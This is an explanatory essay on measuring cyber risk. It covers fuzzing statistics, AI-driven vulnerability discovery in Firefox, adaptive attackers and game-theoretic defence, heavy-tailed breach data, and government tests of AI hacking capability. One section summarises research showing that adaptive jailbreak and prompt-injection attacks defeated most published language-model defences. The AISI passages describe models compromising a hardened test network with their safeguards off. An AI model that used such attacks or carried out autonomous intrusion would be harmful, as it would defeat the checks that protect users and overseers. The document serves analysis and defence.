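Testers can sometimes estimate how much they have missed from how often they still find something new. Imagine a birdwatcher who has seen 1,000 birds, 20 of which were the only one of their species. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

*U* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of species that have turned up exactly once. The idea is that the rarest species she has seen are the best guide to those she hasn't.

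An earlier paper, *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), applied this to fuzzing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Each input is a bird, and the path it takes through the code is its species. Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used library for reading JPEG images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

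Because the fuzzer had seen no crashes, any crash would have counted as something new. The chance that the next input would crash the library was therefore no higher than the chance that it would do something new. Previously, testers could not infer such an upper limit from a day without crashes.

A related formula estimates how many paths exist in total. If *S* is the number found so far and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice, the total is about

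*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

At 12 hours this gives 4,944 + 447² / (2 × 70), or about 6,400 paths. At 24 hours it gives about 5,200. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the 12-hour estimate was apparently too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. Both errors are small enough that they hardly matter for deciding when to stop fuzzing, though they might matter a great deal to someone worried about the last few paths.

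Böhme's probabilities are also less reassuring than they look, because they apply to a single input and attackers can try many. At a chance of 8 in 10 million per input, the fuzzer could still expect to find a new path every 15 minutes. A defender wants to know whether an attacker with a given budget would get in.

More seriously, the estimates cover only the inputs that this fuzzer could generate and the kinds of error that its crash detector could recognise. Böhme acknowledges the first limit, noting that the formula assumes the search will continue as before, while an attacker can read the code and build one unusual input on purpose. His later paper mentions a single-line bug in Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions, that could let an attacker disable the program. Someone found the bug by reading the code carefully, after years of fuzzing had missed it.

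The same mathematics suits ordinary users better than attackers, because users run into bugs more or less by accident, while an attacker may deliberately trigger a bug that no ordinary user would ever meet. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses this mathematics to put an upper limit on the chance that a user will meet an unreported bug. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs, the average estimate never fell below the true figure. The check had to use simulated bugs because real archives don't record how many people encountered each bug.

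### How long a flaw stays secret

Another approach is to estimate how often two people find the same flaw. If a thief is secretly using a flaw in the developer's network, the developer is safer only if someone finds and fixes that particular flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If that rate stayed constant, 44% would be rediscovered within ten years and half within about twelve.

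The low rediscovery rate of 5.7% is weak evidence about the total number of flaws because it is consistent with both a large total and a small one. Software may contain a great many flaws, with people searching in different places, or it may contain few, with the people who keep them secret choosing ones that are hard to find.

Lbath and colleagues also cite a finding that zero-day attacks go on for an average of 312 days before the flaw becomes public. This is compatible with such slow rediscovery because an attack gives its victims something to notice, whereas a flaw that sits unused in someone's collection does not. The average also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered yet, so the true figure is higher if the best-hidden attacks last longest.

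Both figures depend on who was searching and how. Lbath and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind cover flaws found by people and fuzzers. If thousands of people now point the same AI model at the same code, they may well find the same flaws, and rediscovery could become much more common. That would make 5.7% a poor guide to the next ten years. It would also help defenders who search early and fix quickly, and an attacker's private collection of flaws would lose its value sooner.

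### What AI found in old code

Firefox was a good test of whether old software still held many unknown flaws, because security researchers had been examining it for years. In early 2026 its maker, Mozilla, searched the code with Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, and fixed 22 of the security bugs it found in Firefox 148. Mozilla then searched again with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Mozilla post in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in that search.

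Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, according to ETV Bharat's *Mozilla Uses Claude Mythos To Find Hundreds Of Bugs In Firefox Browser* (2026). One of the bugs it described had been in Firefox for 15 years. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen so far. Some attackers are that skilled, so they could have found them too.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. He also said that automated tools could now cover, "as far as we can tell", every kind of bug that leads to a vulnerability, according to Jacobs's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. Mozilla reasoned that there is a limit to how obscure Firefox's bugs can be, because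 people designed it in separate parts so that they could understand it. It warned that this might change if AI writes code that people cannot follow.

More flaws turned up within months. In October, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 security fixes for bugs that OpenAI's tools helped find. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The two counts may overlap.

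These later finds don't refute Holley, because a finite number of flaws can still be large. Any program's flaws are trivially finite, but it matters to users whether there are few enough to find them all, and whether Mozilla removes flaws faster than its new code adds them. The later finds do suggest that April's search missed some bugs, unless those bugs were introduced by newer code.

The counts of 22, 271 and 167 don't show whether the flaws are running out, because the searcher changed each time. Testing that would require keeping the code unchanged and repeating the same search with the same effort. If three such searches found 100, 50 and then 25 new flaws, about 200 would be a reasonable estimate of the total that this searcher could find, but not of all the flaws in the code.

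Companies seldom publish enough data for that calculation. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) asks them to report how many searches they ran, what the failed ones cost and how many findings were duplicates. Without those figures, 271 flaws could come from a brief search or an exhaustive one.

The number of bugs found can depend heavily on who is searching. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven AI models on finding bugs in the core of Windows. The best found 116 different bugs, the next best found 56, and the worst found 4. An assessor who had only the worst model might have thought the code had very few bugs. Knowing how much of the code the model had examined would not have helped, because across the 84 searches the number of functions inspected had almost no correlation with the number of bugs found (−0.04).

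The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities across all software more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 entries in the CVE list, the standard international catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, from January to October 2025, and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as they had in 2025, though outside the Linux kernel the age of a bug is known for only 2–3% of records. About 2.5% of the 2026 entries credit an AI system. Most entries name no tool at all, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

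Lbath and colleagues see "no sign of exhaustion so far" in the code whose age they could establish. That is a fair description, but it is little evidence of how many flaws are left, because a much better search tool will increase discoveries at first whether many or few remain. One earlier study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that discoveries in the OpenBSD operating system declined after years of audits. A slowdown under steady searching would be better evidence of depletion, but in October 2026 the monthly count was still rising.

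If defenders are using up the flaws that attackers rely on, attacks through unknown flaws should become rarer. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, looked for this effect in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a small group of large, mostly American firms early access to Mythos Preview. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, these firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. The probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%.

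The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number they exploited did not change. If a firm discloses 100 flaws, of which attackers are using two, and then discloses another 100 that nobody is using, the share halves but the attackers lose nothing. Mosk interprets the result as a sign that the model found flaws before attackers did, which is plausible. The benefit would then be later attacks that never happen, which a study that follows each flaw for one to three months cannot count.

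## Attackers who respond to the defence

Fixing one flaw may only send attackers to another. An engineer can treat the chance of an earthquake as a property of the place, because strengthening one building doesn't make the next earthquake strike its neighbour. The chance of an attack depends on the choice of an adaptive adversary, who considers what is worth stealing, how well its owner protects it and what else there is to attack. A new defence can change that choice, so the record of past attacks may not show what the defence will achieve.

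### Two entrances to one file

Suppose thieves can reach the developer's weights file through two entrances. Entrance A is the login page that staff use from home, and entrance B is a connection that a supplier uses for maintenance. Of every 100 thieves, 80 try A and 20 try B, and half succeed at each. (All the figures are invented.)

The developer now hardens A, so that only 10% of attempts there succeed. A model that keeps the frequency of attacks fixed predicts an overall success rate of

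0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18,

which is a fall from 50% to 18%. But if the thieves see the change and all move to B, half of them still get in, and the developer has gained nothing.

The result will often fall somewhere in between, because switching has a cost. A thief who has spent months befriending someone on the login team can't use that friendship at B. If the file is worth $1 million to each thief, an attempt at A now brings in $100,000 on average and an attempt at B brings in $500,000. A thief will therefore switch if it costs less than $400,000. Suppose half of the thieves at A can switch for $100,000 and the other half would have to spend $600,000. Then 40 of the 100 stay at A, 60 attack B, and the success rate is

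0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34.

In general it is 0.18 + 0.32*s*, where *s* is the share of A's thieves who switch.

Some thieves may give up altogether. If every attempt also costs $150,000, the 40 who stayed at A would lose money by trying. That leaves 60 attempts, all at B, of which 30 succeed. Hardening A has cut the number of thefts from 50 to 30, yet the success rate is back at 50%. A developer who watched only the success rate would conclude that hardening A had not helped.

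Risk is harder to forecast when attackers adapt, but strength is still well defined. Entrance A stops 90% of attempts and entrance B stops 50%, whichever the thieves prefer. Against a thief who knows both figures and can use either entrance, the file's protection is only as strong as entrance B. To forecast the number of thefts, the developer also needs to know how thieves decide.

### Multiplying threat by vulnerability

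A common formula leaves that decision out. It multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs) and consequence (the resulting loss). *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a seven-step method of this kind for owners of critical infrastructure.

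Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that such formulas are a poor guide to spending on protection against terrorists, partly because they ignore correlations between the three numbers. Suppose the developer's login server is out of date in half of all weeks. Attacks succeed 80% of the time in those weeks and always fail in the others. Thieves can tell the difference, so they attack in 20% of the bad weeks and never in the good ones. An assessor who averages over the year finds a threat of 10% a week and a vulnerability of 40%, and multiplies them to get a risk of 4%. The true weekly chance of theft is 8%. If the supplier's connection has a steady threat of 12% and a steady vulnerability of 50%, its risk is 6%, so the assessor will wrongly rank it as a greater danger than the login server.

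The formula gives the right answer if vulnerability means the chance of success in the attacks that actually occur, which is 80%. But nobody can find that figure just by inspecting the server, because it depends on when thieves choose to attack. Brown and Cox (2011) make a similar point about patience in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. An attacker who waits until success is nearly certain will succeed more often than one who attacks at the first reasonable chance, even if both face the same defences.

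Cox also objected that the products can't be added together and don't show where to spend money. If thieves could copy the same file through either entrance, adding the two risks would count some of the loss twice, since a second theft does less damage than the first. Suppose $5 million could reduce either a $40 million expected loss by $2 million or a $20 million expected loss by $15 million. The developer should spend it on the smaller risk, even though ranking the risks by size would put it second.

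### Forecasts that attackers can read

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker reads the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. He carries out the attack ranked third, so the forecast would have been wrong whatever order the experts had chosen.

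Another attacker has little idea which attacks would work, so he carries out whichever one the experts rank as most likely to succeed. Their first choice is then always correct, but it would be even if they had ranked the attacks at random. The accuracy of a ranking therefore depends on how the attacker uses it, which no one can tell from the ranking alone.

Secrecy would solve this problem, but the attacker may still learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose between two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared defender. The defender can prepare heavily for B, which would save 900,000 of those lives, or partly for both, which would save 800,000 under either plan. Based on what the defender knows, B is the attacker's better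 choice, so a conventional analysis recommends preparing for B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. He chooses B 60% of the time and otherwise falls back on A. Preparing for B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, and preparing for both saves 576,000. The chance that he tries A could be 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on what he can discover, and the defender cannot tell which.

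On Brown and Cox's own figures, better information helps the attacker. The chance of a successful attack is 72% when he can research both plans fully, compared with 60% when he can't research either. They nevertheless say that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both fully, because he stays at home if neither would work. That does reduce the chance of an attack to 72%, but every attack he makes then succeeds.

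Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too, even if they are complete. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented figures:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. But a defender who can't tell the groups apart sees only the combined figures in the bottom row and spends the budget on stopping type A. Type A looks more dangerous there only because elite attackers nearly always chose it, perhaps for a bigger prize. If better defences against A lead elite attackers to switch to B, their success rate rises from 50% to 91%.

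### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first assessment of the risk of bioterrorism. It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method that grew out of the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Analysts split an accident into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. The method suits equipment such as pumps and valves, whose failures aren't deliberate.

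In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council severely criticised the department's assessment. It found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. More careful analysts could have corrected the mathematics, but the last objection was to the method itself.

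Ezell and colleagues defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that a probability always reflects what somebody currently knows, so assigning one to a terrorist's action is not fundamentally different from assigning one to a mechanical failure. Intelligence agencies watch terrorists constantly, and their information, though incomplete, is some of the best available. Analysts can turn it into probabilities and use them alongside other models of terrorists' behaviour. The expected loss would then be "a useful first-order indicator" of risk. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know.

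In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts' probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell had pointed to a crisis-forecasting programme with a target of 80% accuracy. But an evaluation of it found that simple models could come close to the target largely by predicting that current conditions would continue. A model that did only this would miss the start and end of every conflict.

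Brown and Cox have the better argument, though the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. An analyst can put a probability on an attacker's choice. A good forecaster might say that 80% of thieves will attack entrance A if the developer leaves it alone and 40% if the developer hardens it. But the analyst shouldn't use the 80% to predict what hardening would achieve. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, and object only to analyses that leave it out.

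Their defence of their own methods is weaker. Ezell objected that their small examples don't show that these methods would work for real terrorism risks. They answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That answer defends their criticism well, but it isn't evidence that their alternatives would protect thousands of real targets.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

Cox's alternative is a two-level game-theoretic model. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each available defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the defender best off after that response.

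Suppose the developer could spend the same money to reduce the success rate at each entrance to 30%. If the thieves never change their habits, hardening A alone is better, because it cuts the overall rate to 18%. If they always respond, hardening A alone leaves the rate at 50%, while hardening both cuts it to 30%. A developer using a two-level model would therefore harden both.

To work out the best response, the developer has to know what the thieves want, what resources each attack would take and what they can see. Many game-theoretic models also assume that each side knows the other's aims, and knows that the other knows. Real thieves may not have noticed that A is harder, or may never have heard of B. If they want to destroy the file, they may ignore both entrances and look for the backups.

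Rios Insua, Rios and Banks tried to relax these assumptions in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). Their defender treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Describe the decision as the attacker might see it, with the options, costs, gains and chances of success.
2. Give a probability distribution to everything about it that the defender doesn't know, such as what the file is worth to the attacker.
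3. Draw values from these distributions many times, and work out the attacker's best choice each time.
4. Use the share of draws in which the attacker picks each option as the forecast for that defence.
5. Repeat this for every possible defence, and choose the one with the best expected result.

In the simplest version of the two-entrance example, the developer is unsure only whether the thieves will notice the change. Let *q* be the probability that they notice and all switch to B. Hardening A alone gives the thieves an expected success rate of 0.18 + 0.32*q*, and hardening both gives 0.30, so hardening A alone is better if *q* is below 37.5%. An adviser who puts *q* at 10% and another who puts it at 60% will recommend different defences. The method shows that they disagree about *q*, but not whose estimate is right, and the calculation gives an equally exact answer whether *q* comes from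 good intelligence or a guess.

Attackers may try to predict what the defender will do, partly by guessing what the defender expects of them. Each side could go on anticipating the other's guesses forever, so the defender also has to decide how far to follow this reasoning.

A simpler approach lets the probabilities of attack change with the defences. In McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy's *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (2007), attackers shift their preferences in response to security spending. A crude rule of this sort would keep the thieves' original four-to-one preference for A but weight each entrance by the chance of succeeding there. After the hardening, 44% of thieves would still choose A, and about 32% of all attempts would succeed. This model doesn't require every thief to find the best option, but the analyst still has to estimate how strongly thieves respond.

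Brown and Cox recommend another approach for defenders who can't estimate such probabilities. The defender considers every set of probabilities consistent with what is known, and picks the defence with the least bad worst case. Here that means hardening both entrances, which limits the thieves' success rate to 30% in the worst case, rather than 50%. The developer no longer needs to know *q*, but if the thieves hardly ever switch, it will have accepted a success rate of 30% when it could have had one close to 18%. The calculation also covers only the attacks on the list, so it doesn't account for thieves who find a third entrance.

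### Why most possible attacks never happen

A model in which attackers always find the weakest point predicts far more crime than people experience. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley noted that most of the internet's roughly two billion users ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% shared a password across accounts. Yet fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year, according to estimates.

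Their explanation is that criminals who attack millions of people at once need to make a profit on average. In simplified form, an attack on *N* people pays only if

(1 − *F*) × *N* × *p* × *G* > *C*,

where *F* is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud, *p* is the average chance that a person falls for the attack, *G* is the average gain from each victim, and *C* is the cost of the whole campaign.

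Suppose a woman uses her dog's name as the password for a bank account containing $100. A thief can't easily take the money, because he doesn't know which customers have such a password. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, that a program could discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it could discover the bank username for 1%. The thief then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If 100 thieves try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. Each thief then makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person he tries.

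Careless people are safer than their own precautions would make them, because the careful majority makes the attack unprofitable. It also helps if people are careless in different ways. A million people who all choose the password "abcdefg" are worth attacking, but a million who choose the names of pets, singers and football teams may not be.

Criminals may also ignore a weakness because they have an easier option. Researchers found a way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without its PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use it, since the terminals also accepted American cards, which had no PIN protection. An absence of attacks on a system may therefore mean only that other targets are easier.

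Florêncio and Herley have shown how widespread carelessness could coexist with little harm, but they haven't proved that their explanation is correct, because they didn't measure criminals' costs and their 1% figures are suppositions. They also exclude attackers who are after a particular victim, including advanced persistent threats (skilled groups that pursue a chosen target for a long time). A thief who wants one developer's weights can put in the effort to study that developer and look for its weakest point. Even for ordinary users, Florêncio and Herley assume that studying each victim takes a lot of effort. If software greatly reduced that effort, more of those users' bad habits would become worth exploiting.

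### Tests that never change

A developer who tests a defence against the same attacks every time repeats the mistake of the fixed-frequency model in the laboratory. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 recent defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which get a model to reveal harmful knowledge, and others to stop prompt injections, which trigger malicious actions remotely. According to the original reports, attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and spent considerable resources, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

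The original scores could still have been accurate for the attacks in the original tests. Researchers usually evaluate such defences with a fixed set of harmful texts, or with weak automated attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. In the terms of Littlewood and colleagues, these tests measured resistance to attackers who put almost no effort into defeating the particular defence. The newer result describes attackers who put in a lot. It doesn't show how often a casual attacker would succeed, and 12 defences may not be typical of those in use. But for a developer worried about determined thieves, the newer figure matters far more than the original scores.

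The test of two-person approval for the weights file covered only one attack, because every team started from a stolen login. To measure the strength of the whole system protecting the file, the developer has to tell an attacking team about the defences and let it choose its own way in.

### When people are rewarded for the number

Defenders also change their behaviour when someone rewards them for a metric. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. The usual summary is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

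Suppose the developer has 200 machines and starts paying its engineers a bonus if 95% of the machines have the latest updates. Ten machines store the weights, and nobody likes restarting them because that interrupts important work. The engineers update the other 190 and collect the bonus. The developer can truthfully report that the share of updated machines rose from, say, 70% to 95%, but a thief who wants the weights faces the same ten outdated machines as before.

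The metric might have predicted breaches quite well before the bonus. When nobody was paid for updates, a low figure could have been a sign of a careless team, and careless teams may well have suffered more breaches. In that case, an analyst who checked the metric against past breaches would have found it valid. The bonus gave engineers a reason to raise the figure without becoming more careful, so that evidence no longer applies.

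Fixed tests can also be gamed. If a regulator publishes the attacks it will use, a company can block those attacks and little else, and thieves can read the same list and look for what it leaves out. Having outsiders devise new attacks each year makes the test harder to game, but a better score could mean either that the defences have improved or that this year's attacks were easier.

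## Threats that change faster than data accumulate

A process is stationary if its probabilities don't change over time. A die is as likely to show a six this year as last year, so old rolls are as useful as new ones for estimating the chance of a six. If somebody swaps the die for one weighted differently, the old rolls become misleading, however many there are. Anyone who estimates security from past attacks has to assume that attacks are stationary, and that assumption can fail even if no attacker studies the defence.

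### How old records go out of date

Three things can change around the developer's weights file. People may try to steal it more often, perhaps because the model becomes famous. Attackers may become more capable, for instance because AI models find flaws that people had missed. The system may also change as the developer hires staff, opens a data centre or replaces its login software.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that thieves make one attempt a year, with a 10% chance of success. If attempts double, better tools raise the chance of success to 20%, and a badly configured data centre raises it further to 30%, the expected number of thefts rises from 0.1 to 0.6 a year. These changes can all happen without anyone reacting to a defence, whereas thieves who leave a hardened entrance for a weaker one do so because the developer hardened the first.

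More attempts raise only the risk, while a change to the system can alter its strength. Better attack tools are harder to classify. The developer claimed that ten skilled criminals working for a year would fail nine times in ten. If new software lets ten people do the work of fifty, that claim may become false even though the developer's network has not changed. A claim about strength therefore needs a date or a list of the attacker's tools.

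### Averages that lag behind

Suppose incidents of some kind number 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years. The average is 6.2 a year, but if the doubling continues, next year will bring 32, about five times as many. The obvious remedy is to drop the older years:

| Years used | Incidents | Yearly average | Next year's 32, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 31 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
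| Last three | 28 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Last two | 24 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Last one | 16 | 16 | 2 |

Even the latest year's data gives only half the right answer, and it covers just 16 incidents. If thieves succeeded in 2 of them, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 38%. Adding older incidents would narrow the range, but thieves used older tools in those attacks. A single developer has even less data, since its own records may contain no incidents.

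### What breach records show

Researchers have looked for trends mostly in records of stolen or exposed personal data, which are easy to count. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), Maillart and Sornette examined 956 incidents, mainly American, from 2000 to November 2008. The rate of incidents grew faster than exponentially until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the proportions of large and small losses were about the same before and after that date. They were also similar across companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

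These records cover only incidents that became public, so some of the growth may have come from increased reporting. The recorded dates can also be later than the start of an incident. The largest entry, an attack on the retailer TJX that probably exposed more than 90 million identities, is dated January 2007, but the attack had been going on for several years by then.

Maillart and Sornette concluded that all organisations are equally vulnerable, whatever security they have. Their data can't support this, because every organisation in the records had already lost something. Two companies may lose similar amounts per break-in, even if thieves break into one of them far more often.

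### Why averages jump when nothing has changed

The sizes of these losses have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous incidents are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Among incidents of at least 70,000 identities, Maillart and Sornette found that the share reaching size *V* is roughly

P(size ≥ *V*) = (70,000 / *V*)^0.7.

Incidents ten times as large are about a fifth as common, so together they account for twice as many lost identities. The same is true of each further tenfold increase in size, so a few giant incidents dominate the total. If this pattern had no upper limit, the average loss per incident would be infinite. In real records, the average keeps jumping as larger incidents turn up, and more data won't settle it.

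Total loss can grow faster than the length of the record even if incidents arrive at a constant rate, which can look like a worsening threat. By Maillart and Sornette's formula, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total loss by about 2.7, because a longer record has more chances to include an extremely large loss.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tested whether data breaches were growing in size or frequency, as reported. They took 2,253 American breaches made public between 2005 and September 2015, and separated malicious ones from careless ones, such as lost laptops. They fitted flat lines and curves to the data, with a penalty for needless complexity. The flat lines fit best, indicating that neither kind of breach had become larger or more frequent in ten years.

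Security companies had been reporting large increases in breaches. Symantec, for example, reported that breaches rose by 62% from 2012 to 2013, and that exposed records rose by 493%, or 282% after correcting one badly overstated breach. Edwards and colleagues simulated many years of breaches from their model, which had no trend. A 62% rise in breaches occurred in 14% of the year-to-year changes, and a 282% rise in records in 17.6%, so the reported increases could easily have been due to chance.

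The median malicious breach in the model exposed 3,141 records, while the fitted values imply an average of about 680,000, more than 200 times the median.

Heavy tails also make real changes harder to spot. Edwards and colleagues fitted their model to data up to September 2014 and used it to predict the following year. The total records exposed stayed within the model's 95% range. But the year included thefts from the health insurer Anthem (80 million records) and the dating site Ashley Madison (37 million), and only about 1% of the simulations had breaches of those two sizes in the same year. One year of data couldn't show whether this was bad luck or the start of a worse period.

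The two teams also used different formulas for breach size. Edwards and colleagues preferred a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, and said its tail was indistinguishable from the earlier power law. But even if both formulas fit the large breaches equally well, only the log-normal has a finite average, because a power law with an exponent of 0.7 and no upper limit has none.

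Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, capped the power law for breach sizes, which makes the average finite but dependent on the cap. With an exponent of 0.7, raising the cap from 100 million identities to a billion would increase the average large incident from about 1.3 million to 2.7 million. They also found that the tail had grown heavier since 2007, which is hard to reconcile with the stable sizes that Edwards and colleagues reported.

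The size of losses matters more for measuring risk than for measuring strength, since the chance that thieves get in doesn't depend on how much they steal. An insurer needs to know both the chance of a loss and its size, and pooling many customers may not help if one giant loss can exceed all the others combined. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), earlier research had given risk managers no proven way to judge which heavy-tailed cyber risks were suitable for pooling.

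Recent British figures also show some stability. In the government's 2025–26 survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, about the same as a year earlier, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. But 38% of businesses reported phishing, which is so common that the total could stay steady even if rarer, more skilled attacks changed a lot.

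The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It had counted 204 in its previous annual review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026). That would be a fall of about 60% if the category meant the same thing in both years. But the agency's head also said it had dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure between June 2025 and May 2026, so the trend probably depends on which incidents one counts.

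The findings of stability count against the claim that security data are always out of date. If Edwards and colleagues are right, a ten-year-old American breach was as informative in 2015 as a new one. Attackers and defenders may have improved at similar speeds. Schneier, in *Evidence Shows Data Breaches Not Increasing*, quotes the team's comparison with the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If that is the explanation, the stability would last only as long as neither side improved faster than the other.

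### How fast AI attackers are improving

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks one part of what attackers can do. It gives models hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Doubling every eight months would multiply the length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months would multiply it by nearly six. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or part of a new, faster trend.

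The 4.7-month estimate is less exact than it looks. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, few people have been timed on them, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. Leaving out any one model, however, moves the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

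Estimates of how fast AI's offensive cyber capabilities are growing depend on the starting date. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

AISI has since had to build harder tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had defeated it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to CursDeGuvernare's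 *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, but models still improved faster than it predicted.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network was in some ways easier to attack than a well-guarded real one. No human defenders were watching it, one of Windows's main password protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he advised organisations to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

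AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays that small, an attack that only a leading AI company can mount today may be available to ordinary criminals within months.

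### An attacker with no past

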